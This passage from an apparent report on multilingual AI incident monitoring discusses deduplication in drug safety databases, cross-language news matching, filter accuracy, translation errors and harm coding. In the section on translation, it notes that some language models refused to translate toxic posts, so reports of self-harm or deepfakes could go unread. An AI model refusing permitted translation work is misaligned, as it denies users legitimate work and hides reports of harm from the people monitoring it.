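Norén then asked the Norwegian centre about the five apparent false alarms. The two reports in the highest-scoring pair of all had different ages and dates and no reaction in common, but shared six of seven drugs. They were real duplicates, sent in by two doctors at the same hospital. Another pair was probably a duplicate too. The other three pairs came from one dentist, who had reported the same reaction to the same drug in different patients. True precision was therefore at least 76%, and the list of known duplicates had been incomplete.

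### Checks by national centres

In a later, larger test, Tregunno, Fink and colleagues ran vigiMatch, the working version of the model, on the 3.7 million reports that entered VigiBase from 2000 to 2010 (*Performance of Probabilistic Method to Detect Duplicate Individual Case Safety Reports*, 2014). The British, Danish and Spanish centres then checked the suspected duplicates from their own countries against their fuller national records.

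| | UK | Denmark | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of suspected duplicates checked | 100 | 80 | 276 |
| Confirmed or likely duplicates | 86% | 64% | 33% |
| Not duplicates but related in another way | 11% | 31% | 53% |
| Share of the duplicates that were new to the centre | 60% | 38% | 89% |
| Approximate checking time per group | 3.6 minutes | 6 minutes | 3.9 minutes |

Tregunno and colleagues think the poor Spanish result may reflect good earlier work by regional and national staff, who had already removed many duplicates, so more of the similar pairs left in the data were look-alikes. The same software can have a precision of 86% or 33% depending on how the reports were processed beforehand. Improving the first matching step in AI incident monitoring should therefore make the second step appear to perform worse.

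Fewer than 10% of the flagged groups in any country were wholly unrelated, and most people would have mistaken some of those for duplicates. Two Spanish reports described different 12-year-old girls who each had flushing, a headache and skeletal pain on 27 October 1998 after a hepatitis B vaccine. Vaccination campaigns give the same product to similar people on the same day, much as a company does when it updates a chatbot for all its users overnight. Fifty complaints the next morning could describe separate harms in nearly identical words.

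VigiMatch could not match 49% of the reports because they contained too little information. Tregunno and colleagues identified these by comparing each report with itself and setting it aside if even that perfect match scored below the threshold. Two thirds of doctors' reports passed, but only 26% of those from consumers and other non-professionals did. Social media posts about AI would probably pass no more often, since many leave out the place, the date or the version of the product.

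### What went wrong in smaller countries

The older vigiMatch model turned out to be weak on vaccine reports and on reports from small countries. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which maintains VigiBase, rebuilt it. In one African country with 19,042 reports, the old model flagged 42,933 pairs, and removing the suspected duplicates would have deleted 5,679 reports, or 30%. A doctor checked 15 of the flagged pairs and found no duplicates. In a second African country, the old model would have deleted 20% of reports, and none of the 15 pairs checked was a duplicate. Finding no duplicates in a sample of only 15 is compatible with a precision of up to about 20%, but even then most of the flagged pairs would have described different patients.

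The old model measured rarity by worldwide frequencies. A drug that a public health programme gives to much of one country's population may be rare in the global database, so any two reports from that programme received a large bonus for the drug and another for the country, which is the double counting in the chatbot example above. The new model, vigiMatch2025, drops the country field and, for two reports from one country, uses the frequencies of drugs and reactions in that country. It also collects dates from the free text and learns from labelled pairs how much weight to give each kind of evidence, separately for drugs and vaccines. In the same two African countries, it would delete 1.5% and 2.8% of reports, and 6 and 13 of the 15 pairs checked were real. In a European country with about 1,000 reports, the old model did slightly better, with 8 real pairs out of 15, compared with 6 for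 the new model.

To measure overall precision, Barrett and colleagues fed random pairs to each model until it had flagged 100, which a doctor examined. For drugs, 54 of the new model's 100 were correct, compared with 41 of the old model's. For vaccines, 92 of the new model's were correct. To measure recall, they used duplicates that the American, British, Dutch and Spanish authorities had confirmed, along with some of Uppsala's own. Across these sets, the new model's recall for drugs ranged from 40% to 86%, and the old model's from 24% to 53%.

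The point about local frequencies applies directly to AI incidents. If a multilingual monitor learns what is rare from mostly American news, it would treat two reports naming the same product as strong evidence of a match, even when that product is popular in Kenya or Portugal, where the reports come from. It would then merge separate incidents most often in the countries where it already has the fewest reports.

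### Matching text within and across languages

Newspaper articles and posts have no coded fields, so software has to extract the fields or compare the text directly. The FDA does some of both. It runs software that reads the free-text accounts in all past and incoming drug reports, according to *Artificial Intelligence-based Deduplication Algorithm for Classification of Duplicate Reports*, an entry on AI use at the US health department (HHS).

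Comparing the text of reports works well for finding duplicates, but produces many more false matches when the reports share a subject. Janiczak and colleagues converted each report into an embedding and measured the similarity between embeddings. With one cut-off, this caught 96% of duplicate pairs and wrongly accepted 6% of random unrelated pairs. They then compared only reports from the same safety review, which all concerned one drug or drug class and one type of harm. A slightly stricter cut-off caught 92% of these duplicates but accepted 30% of unrelated pairs. If an AI incident monitoring team had 100 reports about chatbots and self-harm, they would form 4,950 pairs. If 30 of those pairs were duplicates, the method would find about 28 of them at these rates and wrongly match nearly 1,500 unrelated pairs. Text similarity can therefore select pairs for closer review, but can't establish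 on its own that two reports describe the same incident.

All of those reports were in English. The simplest way to compare reports in two languages is to translate them all into one language. Any matching method then works, but a translation error can turn a strong match into a mismatch, especially an error in a product's name. The main alternative is a multilingual embedding, which comes from a model trained to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, whatever their language.

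The standard test of that approach is SemEval-2022 Task 8, a research competition in which programs rated how similar two news articles were. People had already rated each pair on a four-point scale for overall similarity and for details such as place, time and the people named. *HFL at SemEval-2022 Task 8* reports 4,964 training pairs in eight language combinations and 4,593 test pairs in 18. *GateNLP-UShef at SemEval-2022 Task 8* (2022) notes that the only cross-language pairs in the training data were German and English. Programs therefore had to handle most cross-language combinations without any examples.

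The program in *Wolfies at SemEval-2022 Task 8* (2022) reached a correlation of only 0.288 with the human ratings, where 1 would be perfect. Its developers blamed this largely on tools that did not support Polish, Turkish and several other languages in the test. The program did well on supported languages, so a trial in English would not have revealed the problem.

Hanley and Durumeric (2025), in *Hierarchical Level-Wise News Article Clustering via Multilingual Matryoshka Embeddings*, reached 0.816 on the same test. Scores ranged from 0.859 for Spanish and English to 0.693 for German and English, the only one of the language combinations in the original training data. These differences partly reflect which articles the organisers happened to pair, but a good result for Spanish still doesn't imply that a system will match German reports equally well.

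Hanley and Durumeric's embedding represents an article at three levels. The first quarter of its numbers captures the broad theme, the first half the topic, and the full list the particular event. To teach the model that names matter, they replaced the names in 10,000 English articles and labelled the altered copies only "somewhat similar" to the originals. An AI incident monitor needs this distinction because reports of two separate incidents involving chatbots and teenagers can differ in little except the names.

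However, a correlation of 0.816 does not measure recall or precision. A program can achieve much of that correlation by recognising that a football report and an election report are unrelated, yet still mistake two lawsuits against the same company for one.

### Names, places and dates as anchors

Translation changes some facts less than it changes wording. In *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2025) reduced each of 470 disasters and terrorist attacks to a "fingerprint" made up of the type of event, the country and the starting date. They then searched 42 million articles in English, Spanish and French from the first half of 2020.

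A simple filter first kept articles that were published within seven days of the date and contained both a word for the type of event and a word for the place. For a storm in India, an article containing "cyclone" and "Kolkata" would pass. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2022–23, was then given the headline and first three sentences of each remaining article and one question to answer, such as whether the text discussed a recent storm in India. The question was in English even when the article was not.

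| Language | Articles after the keyword filter | Articles after the model's check | Share kept | Median per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82,268 | 18,658 | 23% | 13 |
| Spanish | 61,460 | 7,506 | 12% | 1.5 |
| French | 8,571 | 1,277 | 15% | 0 |

On English articles the method scored 94.0 out of 100 on F1, a measure that is high only when precision and recall are both high. The reading step would probably do better today because current models are far more capable than GPT-3.5. The fingerprint is the weaker part of the method for AI incidents. Cai and colleagues could rely on it because no two natural disasters in their data shared a type, country and date, and only 2% of the attacks did. A fingerprint such as "Chatbot, USA, March 2026" could fit dozens of incidents. The seven-day window would also exclude lawsuits and regulators' findings, and many AI harms have no clear starting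 date. Adding the names of the product, company and victim would help, although reports of the Porto case share none of them.

The method also needs an existing list of events. Experts had already recorded the storms and attacks in public databases, but an AI monitor has to build its list from the news, so it has to cluster articles as they arrive. The usual approach, online clustering, compares each new article with the average of every existing cluster, adds it to the nearest one if they are similar enough, and otherwise starts a new cluster. The OECD's search among ten stored summaries is a version of this.

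The order of arrival can then change the result. If the Portuguese newspaper article comes first, it creates a detailed entry that later reports can match. If the daughter's vague post comes first, the article may start a second cluster, and the two reports stay separate unless the software later rechecks its earlier groupings. Hanley and Durumeric avoid this problem by clustering a whole collection at once. Their software merges two groups only if each is the other's nearest neighbour and their similarity exceeds a threshold. A live monitor could recluster recent months of reports every night, but this would take more computing, and some incident numbers would change after people had cited them.

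### Four kinds of report that look alike

Even perfect similarity scores wouldn't settle what to do with a pair, since reports can resemble each other for different reasons.

| Kind | Example from the Porto case | What the monitor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | A second newspaper describes the same hospital stay | Attach it and leave the count alone |
| Follow-up report | A court rules on the man's claim a year later | Attach it and update the outcome |
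| Distinct incident with the same cause | The chatbot gives a woman in Braga the same wrong dose | Count it separately and link the two |
| Composite report | A survey finds that 200 patients got wrong doses | Keep it, but outside the count of incidents |

A follow-up report often resembles the original less than a duplicate does, because it adds new information. Tregunno and colleagues traced 16% of confirmed duplicates in the UK and 32% in Spain to follow-ups that nobody had linked to the original. vigiMatch no longer compares outcomes, because a patient who was ill in one report may have died by the next, and penalising the difference would separate reports of the same case.

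Distinct incidents with the same cause can look more alike than duplicates do, as with the dentist's patients and the Spanish girls. They are also the most important incidents for an early warning system to find. The "variants" that Paeth and colleagues propose would let each harm be counted without a full new entry. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a more sophisticated model, perhaps a language model, could sort the pairs that vigiMatch flags into true duplicates and reports related in another way. This seems the most promising use of language models in matching, since they could carefully read a few hundred difficult pairs but not billions.

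Mengesha and colleagues reduced 77 OECD entries on chatbots and self-harm in 2025 to three individual cases, in which four people were harmed. The same search for 2024 returned 8 entries, which came down to one case. The raw entries therefore rose almost tenfold in a year, while the cases rose from one to three. Most of the original entries concerned either physical self-harm and the lawsuits that followed, or the general tendency of chatbots to respond badly to people in distress. The OECD's software had already grouped the articles behind the 77 entries, so the duplicates among them were ones it had missed.

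The reduction from 77 to three reflects the removal of composites as well as duplicates, so it isn't a duplication rate. A matching program could merge every duplicate and still leave the composites in the total. The three cases also don't cover all reported harms, since the AI Incident Database's twelve entries for 2025 included six individual cases. The other six entries were three composites and three reports of safety tests in which researchers had deliberately drawn out harmful answers. A rise from one case to three is too small to establish a trend, but counted as entries it is a rise from 8 to 77, which looks like an emergency.

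### Chains of matches

Most matching software compares two reports at a time, so the matched pairs must then be combined into groups. The obvious rule is to group all reports connected by any chain of matches, which is how the Loss of Control Observatory's software came to combine six separate data losses. The problem gets worse quickly as the number of reports on a topic grows. Suppose the software has a 2% chance of wrongly linking any two of 100 reports, each about a different incident. Each report then has about two false links on average. If the links fall at random, random network theory predicts that about 80 of the 100 incidents will end up in a single group. At 0.5%, each report would have about half a false link on average, and only small groups would form. Large groups start to form when the average reaches about one false link per report. That average rises with the number of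 reports, so an error rate that is harmless among 50 reports can merge most of a collection of 500.

Barrett and colleagues use a stricter rule when they measure how many reports their model would remove, requiring every report in a group to match every other. This stops chains, but it can also split true groups. Suppose a court filing on the Porto case names the pharmacy chain, the app and the software company. It would match all three earlier reports and correctly join them, but the strict rule would reject the group because those three don't match one another. A reasonable compromise is to let a detailed report join others only if they don't conflict on facts such as the victim's age or the city, and to have a person check large groups.

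### The cost of a wrong merge

Missed matches inflate counts. Norén notes that drug safety software may highlight a problem after as few as three reports, so one or two duplicates can create a false signal. Tregunno and colleagues mention a case in which 20 reports of a very rare reaction turned out to concern one patient. Duplicates are also more common among reports where a false alarm would cause most concern. In VigiBase, vigiMatch flagged 5.2% of reports of deaths as suspected duplicates, compared with 2.5% of all reports it could assess, probably because several people report the same death. Journalists also cover the worst AI incidents repeatedly.

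An analyst who opens the alert can usually see that the same patient appears three times, and the national centres took four to six minutes to correct each group of duplicates. A false merge, which combines reports about different victims into one record, is harder to notice because the count stays below its threshold and nobody has a reason to check.

If F is the seriousness of a false merge and M is the seriousness of a missed match, merging two reports is worthwhile only when the probability that they are duplicates exceeds F ÷ (F + M). This threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally serious and 91% if a false merge is ten times as serious. A monitor looking for new kinds of harm should therefore use a higher threshold than one that produces annual totals, and it could apply both thresholds to the same data.

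It can also avoid some of the choice by linking suspected duplicates without deleting either. Tregunno and colleagues suggest leaving suspected duplicates out of the statistics but showing them to the people who review cases. This also preserves details. Janiczak and colleagues know of no published research on whether to keep the earliest report in a set of duplicates, the most complete one, or a new one that combines them all. The AI Incident Database keeps them all, so it doesn't have to choose.

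### Labelled pairs and live data

The recall figures above measure how well software finds duplicates that were already known. Many of the British, Dutch and Spanish pairs in the test of vigiMatch2025 came from a field in which one report gives the identification number of another. The new model uses that field as evidence, so Barrett and colleagues also measured recall without the field, and the model still beat its predecessor on every set. In VigiBase as a whole, the field links only about 65,000 pairs. The test sets omit duplicates that nobody has linked or noticed, which are probably the hardest to match.

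Some labels are uncertain. When two of the researchers independently judged the pairs flagged by the models, their agreement was 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, clearly better than chance but far from perfect. In other cases, a national centre knew from its own records that two reports were duplicates, but the anonymised versions in VigiBase contained too little information to tell, so no software could reach 100% recall on such a set.

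Sets of labelled pairs also overstate how common duplicates are. Vigimatch2025 examined 20.5 billion random pairs of drug reports and found 54 real duplicates, or one in 380 million. A program that wrongly matched one unrelated pair in a million would look flawless on a test set of a few thousand pairs, but it would produce 20,500 false matches across those 20.5 billion.

News test sets also lose articles over time. The SemEval articles date from early 2020, and when Hanley and Durumeric tried to download 37,394 of them, a third were gone, unavailable or too short to use. To cover 54 languages, they had GPT-4o translate articles from the original ten. A translation keeps the names and details of its source, whereas a German journalist writing independently about the Porto case might leave out the pharmacy and add the daughter. High scores on translated pairs therefore show that the model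 can match reports across languages, but not that it can do so when reporters in different countries choose to mention different details.

The AI Incident Database could provide a more realistic test. Its editors have already grouped thousands of reports by incident, and each report has a language tag, so researchers could check how often software reproduces the editors' groups for each pair of languages. The unrelated reports hardest to tell apart would be those about different incidents involving the same product. The groups would still contain only articles that somebody submitted and an editor recognised, so a monitor would also need to repeat Barrett and colleagues' other test on its own incoming reports. It would run the software on them, draw a random sample of the pairs the software merges, and have people who read both languages check them. To measure what the software fails to merge,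 the monitor would need to take a separate sample of known incidents and search by hand for further reports in each language.

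## Language tests on finding and classifying reports

Matching software can compare only the reports that pass an earlier filter. Filtering is difficult in any language because almost all the incoming text is irrelevant.

### What a filter returns

Suppose a monitor receives 1,000 news events a day, about as many as reach the OECD's software, and 10 of them describe real AI incidents. A filter with 95% recall keeps 9.5 of the 10 on average. If it also rejects 95% of irrelevant events (95% specificity), it wrongly keeps 49.5 of the other 990. Of the 59 events it keeps, 9.5 describe real incidents, a precision of 16%, so staff reject about five items for every one they keep. Raising specificity to 99.5% would cut the false items to about five and raise precision to 66%, whereas perfect recall with the original specificity would raise it only to 17%.

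A filter can score well in tests and still have this problem. *Multilingual Epidemiological Text Classification* (Mutuvi, Boros and colleagues, 2020) tested outbreak filters on news in six languages, where about one article in ten was relevant. The best filter had 88% recall and 85% precision, which implies that it accepted about 1.9% of the irrelevant articles. If only one article in a hundred were relevant, the same recall and error rate would give a precision of about 32%. Most of the irrelevant articles were also easy to reject, since they were general HuffPost stories about topics such as politics and culture. An AI incident monitor has to reject articles about product launches and opinion columns about AI risk, which look much more like incident reports.

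A filter with lower recall in one language makes that language's speakers appear safer. Suppose speakers of two languages each suffer five incidents with the same chatbot in a week, and the monitor issues an alert if it detects at least four in either language. If recall is 90% in the first language and 50% in the second, the chance of an alert is 92% for the first and 19% for the second. Over a year with 100 incidents in each language, the monitor would record 90 in the first and 50 in the second, before accounting for any difference in local press coverage.

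Low specificity has the opposite effect. If a filter wrongly accepts 3% of irrelevant events in one language, it adds about 30 false items a day. The language can then look more dangerous even if the filter misses half of its real incidents. After staff remove the false items, dividing the remaining count by recall gives a fair estimate of the true number of incidents, but only if someone has measured recall in that language.

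### Three ways to handle many languages

The first design translates everything into English and uses one English classifier. BioCaster, an outbreak monitor launched in 2008, originally relied on a structured vocabulary in eight languages, which its developers had to extend by hand to add a language. *BioCaster in 2021* (Meng, Okhmatovskaia and colleagues, 2022) describes its relaunch after a six-year break. The new version translates news from ten languages, including Swahili and Persian, and an English model then picks out the relevant stories. This leaves only one classifier to maintain, but any translation error affects every later step.

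The second design uses a multilingual model to classify the original text. This avoids translation errors, but the model may have been trained on little text in some of the languages.

The third design relies on local keywords and local experts. *PADI-web*, which monitors animal diseases for the French epidemic intelligence system, collects news through queries customised for each language. The Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project (ACLED), a non-profit organisation that records political violence and protests, employs about 200 regional experts, who review its entries in several rounds. They can recognise a new slang word or a local militia that no dictionary lists, but they cost far more than software. The designs also combine well. PADI-web uses software to classify the articles that its local queries find, and an AI incident monitor could do the same and keep its experts for difficult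 cases.

### Accuracy by language

Early tests had too few examples in most languages to support a ranking. Mutuvi and colleagues' test set had 614 articles in English but only 63 in Greek, of which about three were relevant. One filter scored 100 out of 100 on F1 in Greek, but missing one relevant article would have reduced its score to 80. Conventional classifiers that did well in English and French scored zero in Polish and Chinese because they found none of the relevant articles.

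In *SPEED++*, Parekh, Kwan and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid collecting training data in every language. They trained models to recognise infections, deaths, symptoms and other outbreak events using only English tweets about Covid-19, then tested them on other diseases and languages. The version with the best average scored 66.7 on English tweets about dengue and Zika, 65.2 on Hindi, 49.7 on Spanish and 39.2 on Japanese. A keyword list did about as well in Japanese, at 39.7, although the researchers scored it more leniently.

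The same approach detected a surge in Chinese posts about a strange pneumonia by 30 December 2019, without any Chinese training data. A model can misread many posts during a surge and still detect the rise. This tolerance for error helps less with AI incidents, because there may be only a few a month in a given language and each missed report matters more.

Larger language models have narrowed the gaps. *LEMONADE* (Semnani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them on news in 20 languages that ACLED's experts had coded. Each article described a conflict or protest, and the model had to choose one of 25 event types. The last column below gives the score for always guessing the most common type in that language.

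| Language | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.2 | 65.0 | 55.0 | 31.0 |
| Spanish | 76.0 | 66.8 | 55.0 | 33.0 |
| Arabic | 73.8 | 65.2 | 54.0 | 15.8 |
| Burmese | 71.4 | 51.6 | 37.8 | 19.0 |
| Somali | 80.4 | 58.1 | 24.0 | 49.4 |
| Chinese | 85.0 | 46.4 | 66.8 | 89.4 |
| Korean | 85.6 | 71.8 | 51.2 | 98.8 |

Nearly all the Korean articles were about peaceful protests, so a program that labeled every one peaceful without reading it would have scored 98.8. GPT-4o's higher score in Korean therefore does not mean that it reads Korean better than English.

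Comparing two models in the same language is fairer. Replacing GPT-4o with the cheaper GPT-4o mini lowered scores by 7 points in English, 20 in Burmese, 22 in Somali and 39 in Chinese. The OECD uses GPT-4o mini for its first screening, but its losses could be much smaller, because deciding whether a story concerns harm from AI is easier than choosing among 25 types, and the summaries the model reads may be in English. Current models are also far better than either of these. But operators will keep using their cheapest model for the first pass, and that is the model they most need to test in each language.

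Testing only in English would not reveal that training only on English makes a model worse in other languages. When Semnani and colleagues trained a smaller model on all 20 languages to extract whole events, it scored 78.4 overall and 71.6 in English. When trained on English alone, it scored 71.3 in English but only 64.0 overall.

Names were harder to identify than event types. The best of the trained models scored 84.5 on people and organisations that had appeared in its training data, and 12.6 on new ones. AI companies release new products every month, so a monitor needs a list of product names that staff can update without retraining the model.

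### Translation compared with original text

Translation into English usually works better than a classifier trained on a different kind of text, but often worse than one trained on matching data. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, compared the approaches on toxic posts that people wrote in 17 languages. Translation did better in 13 of the 16 languages where the alternative was a classifier trained on other material, such as video comments instead of tweets. Where a classifier had training data from the same source as the test, translation did better in only three of seven. These counts use the best combination of translator and classifier for each language, which an operator would not know in advance. Against one fixed multilingual classifier, translation did better in 12 of 16.

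No such training data exists for AI incidents in most languages, so translation is a sensible starting point. Its advantage grew with translation quality and the amount of text available in the language, so it helped least in the languages with the fewest other options.

Some language models also refused to translate toxic posts. These refusals could cause a monitor to miss reports about self-harm or sexual deepfakes, so it should log each refusal as an unread report instead of an irrelevant one. Extra training on translation reduced refusals in the Meta study, but could make detection less accurate in languages with little text.

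*Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society* (2026) found that, even within one language, whether it is better to classify the original text or a translation can depend on the model. Several models classified Luxembourgish news comments, in the original and in translation, by the attitudes to language they expressed. GPT-5 beat the other models on every version. Its best scores were on the English translations, while DeepSeek's were on the original comments.

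Machines translate into English better than out of it, which helps monitors. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested this on Covid-19 texts in 30 languages. They scored each translation by its overlap with a human one, treating scores below 20 as a substantial loss of information and those above 35 as generally understandable. Meta's NLLB system averaged 41.4 into English and 32.4 out of it. The best system varied widely by language. NLLB scored 5.9 from Dari, a language spoken in Afghanistan, while Aya-101, a multilingual model from Cohere, scored 34.4. NLLB also scored only 14.5 from Latin American Spanish, so low for a widely supported language that a fault in the set-up seems likely.

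### Mixed languages and scripts

Many people mix languages when they write, or use Roman letters for a language that has its own script. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) used 3,153 WhatsApp messages that pregnant women, mothers and carers had sent to an Indian health organisation. Of the 860 Hindi messages, 702 were in Roman letters. One sender asked, in romanised Hindi with the English word "month", what to do in the eighth month of pregnancy. GPT-4o labelled the question too vague to classify, but correctly labelled a similar question in Marathi script as routine.

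The four best models recognised 66.8% of emergencies in native script and 65.4% in Roman letters, so the script made little difference to recall. It had a larger effect on routine messages, of which the models called 12.8% too vague in native script and 25.2% in Roman letters. A monitor that sent vague posts to staff would create extra work for them, while one that discarded vague posts would lose more reports from people who type in Roman letters.

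Rewriting romanised messages in their native script worked slightly better than translating them into English. Qwen3, a Chinese model, scored 70.5 on the romanised messages, 77.1 after GPT-4o translated them, and 78.0 after GPT-4o rewrote them in native script. Translating messages that were already in native script lowered the score from 78.2 to 75.1. A monitor for Indian languages should therefore try converting romanised messages to native script before trying translation.

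### What translation loses

A fluent translation can still misstate whether an incident happened, how certain it is and who was responsible. Negation is an obvious risk, since a language may express it in a single syllable. In Turkish, *söyledi* means "he said" and *söylemedi* means "he did not say". Even when the translation is correct, the software that processes it can misread negation. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that BioCaster's count-based alerts handle negation poorly, for example in reports of a sharp fall in cases. A system that monitors AI incidents could make the same mistake with stories about a chatbot that no longer gives dangerous advice.

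Translation can also remove hedging. A French newspaper that writes *le chatbot aurait conseillé* means the chatbot reportedly gave the advice, and German reporters use a special verb form for the same purpose. A translation that says the chatbot "advised" something presents an allegation as fact. Legal terms cause similar problems. A Portuguese *arguido* is a formal suspect with certain rights, but prosecutors have not necessarily charged that person.

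In translation, slang can turn an innocent phrase into an obscene one, as McGregor and Varela's Korean example showed, and product names can become ordinary nouns. The name of Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, also means "the cat" in French, and the name of ByteDance's Doubao means "bean bun" in Chinese. If a translated report says that "the cat" gave someone advice, a filter looking for AI products would reject it. Software can reduce this risk by extracting product names from the original text before translating it.

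Ticona and Anastasopoulos had people and a small language model, Llama 3.2, rate the urgency of 100 emergencies, such as a major gas leak that required an immediate evacuation. The people gave broadly consistent ratings in English and four other languages. Llama 3.2 rated the gas leak "Critical" in English and Indonesian, "Medium" in Chinese, "Low" in Marathi and "Not Urgent" in Amharic. In 16 of the 30 languages tested, it failed to give a usable answer for at least 80% of the emergencies.

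Some of these differences came from the test material. NLLB had translated the emergencies from English, and its Chinese version of the gas leak uses a word that normally means "atmosphere". A model that rated this leak as moderately urgent may have understood the Chinese correctly. The result is a good reason to distrust a small model's severity ratings across languages, but it doesn't show how much of the problem was poor reading and how much was poor translation. Larger models may do much better.

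### Translating drug reports

Drug companies have already had to translate safety reports on a large scale. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) brings together regulators, companies and academics to write guidance on drug safety. CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) describes a company whose contractor handled reports in 16 languages from 32 countries. Translating a report into English took about half the effort of processing it.

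The contractor introduced an AI translation assistant in 2021, beginning with Portuguese. The software removes personal details, translates the report and passes it to a human translator, who checks all of it. The translator's corrections are used in the next round of training. The pilot cut translation effort by about 30%, and the company added Chinese, Dutch, French, German and Spanish. Fewer than 10% of translations now need correction.

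Within six months, the assistant reached a score of 0.6 on BLEU, which the company treated as equal to a human translator. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference version, on a scale from 0 to 1. It gives little weight to small words that change the meaning, so a translation of a 20-word sentence that was perfect except for a missing "not" in the middle would score about 0.86. The share of translations needing correction is a better guide, though it doesn't show how serious the remaining errors are.

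The company has considered checking only a sample, but according to CIOMS it still checks everything. An AI monitor can't have people read 1,000 translated events a day. It could instead have a speaker of the original language check every report that contributes to an alert, along with a random sample of those the filter rejected. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if 100 translations contain no serious errors, the error rate could still be about 3%. The company's experience covers six widely used languages, so it is weak evidence about Amharic or Burmese.

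### One code for the same harm in every language

To count translated reports together, analysts also need shared categories. Drug safety specialists use the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), which gives each term a number that stays the same in every translation. Headache, for example, is 10019211 in German, Portuguese and Japanese. Specific terms belong to broader groups, so analysts can count reports of one reaction or of all nervous system disorders. MedDRA also separates accidental from intentional overdose, while the daughter's word *Überdosis* in the Porto case could mean either.

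The dictionary removes differences between languages, but two people can still judge the same reaction differently and choose different codes for it, as the mismatched codes in the FDA's duplicate reports showed.

An equivalent list for AI would need to give each harm a fixed number and a definition. Native speakers would supply the everyday words for it in their language. The list would need terms specific enough to reveal a new problem, and broader groups for harms too rare to count separately. The harm to the person, the system's behaviour and the type of system should have separate codes, because the same injury can have many causes. In the Porto case, these would be internal bleeding, wrong dosing advice and a customer-service chatbot. Internal bleeding could keep its existing MedDRA code. Numbers should keep their meaning when the list changes, or a revision could be mistaken for a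 trend in the reports.

The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, meets some of these needs. It has 29 criteria, including separate ones for the type and severity of harm, so authorities in different countries could fill in the same form. But its harm types are broad, such as physical, psychological and economic harm. The Porto case and a self-driving car crash would both count as physical harm, so someone would have to read the free-text descriptions to notice a rise in dosing errors.

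MIT researchers use a numbered scheme, which is closer to MedDRA in form. Code 4.3, for example, covers fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and the number could stay the same in any language. However, the scheme classifies risks more than injuries. Wrong dosing advice could fit under false information, overreliance on AI or lack of capability, and a monitor that used all three would split one problem across three counts. Code 4.3 also covers both a cloned voice asking a grandmother for money and a fake investment video, although the two call for different warnings. Both schemes are useful for broad statistics, but neither is detailed enough to detect a new harm early. The quickest fix would probably be to add a third level of specific harms beneath MIT's codes and test it in several languages.

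### What the test scores leave out

Many multilingual tests begin with English text. *CrisiLangs* (2026), for example, covers 1,000 emergencies with descriptions in English and machine translations into Italian, Bulgarian, German and Greek. Researchers can therefore compare languages on identical content, but the Greek items lack local slang, institutions and spelling habits.

Machine-translated text differs recognisably from native writing. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier trained without any machine-translated English still identified it as translated with 90% accuracy. A filter can therefore do well on translated test items and still fail on a complaint someone typed in Greek on a phone.

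Human labels have limits too. MIT uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database, and says that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. As with the Loss of Control Observatory's scoring, this shows that the model reads reports much as the experts do, but not that the reports are true. If the experts and the model all read the same English translation, an error in it, such as a missing "not", will mislead them all.

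A useful test would take native reports from the monitor's own stream, including those the filter rejected, and have two speakers of each language label them independently. With 50 real incidents in a language, a measured recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. If one event in a hundred is a real incident, finding those 50 means reading about 5,000 events, which would take each reader more than 80 hours at one minute per event. That is feasible for ten languages but probably not for 133, so most languages that a monitor lists as supported will have no measured recall.

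## Comparisons with fuller records that show what goes unreported

A filter can detect only harms that somebody has written about. To learn how many harms go unreported, researchers need a second record that doesn't depend on anyone choosing to report, such as hospital charts or compulsory accident forms. They can then check how much of that record also appears in voluntary reports or the news. Drug safety specialists have made dozens of these comparisons. The most detailed one for AI incidents covers self-driving cars in California.

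### Drug reactions that nobody reported

To measure under-reporting of drug reactions, researchers typically go through the records of every patient on a ward, list the suspected reactions, and check how many reached the national reporting system. Hazell and Shakir pooled 37 such studies from 12 countries in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006). The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

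The median is not a reliable correction factor, because reporting rates vary too much between studies. If doctors report 6% of reactions, the true number is about 17 times the number of reports. But across the middle half of the studies, the right multiplier ranges from about 6 to 50, and the other half lie outside that range. Nobody can say in advance which multiplier applies to a new drug, let alone to a chatbot.

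Doctors don't reliably report serious reactions either. Hazell and Shakir found that 95% of all reactions and 80% of serious ones went unreported in some studies of general practice, but in hospital studies, 95% of serious reactions went unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin blisters and peels away. Canada had 674 episodes in six years, and its national programme received reports of 4% of them. By contrast, staff at one Australian centre reported 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Two places can record similar harms at very different rates, so their counts are weak evidence of which place is safer.

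Researchers can also compare rates without matching individual patients. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the reactions found through active follow-up per 10,000 doses used. This requires good exposure figures, which outsiders rarely have for AI. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot would be to read a random sample of its conversations and look for harmful answers, but only the company has those conversations.

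### Reports that follow publicity

The share of harms that people report can also change over time. The Weber effect is a pattern in which reports on a new drug rise until about the end of its second year on sale and then fall, even if doctors prescribe it as often as before. It is named after a researcher who described it in reports on anti-inflammatory drugs in the 1980s. A plausible reason is that doctors watch new drugs closely and stop reporting reactions they have come to expect. If the effect is general, a two-year-old drug will look more dangerous than an equally risky ten-year-old one.

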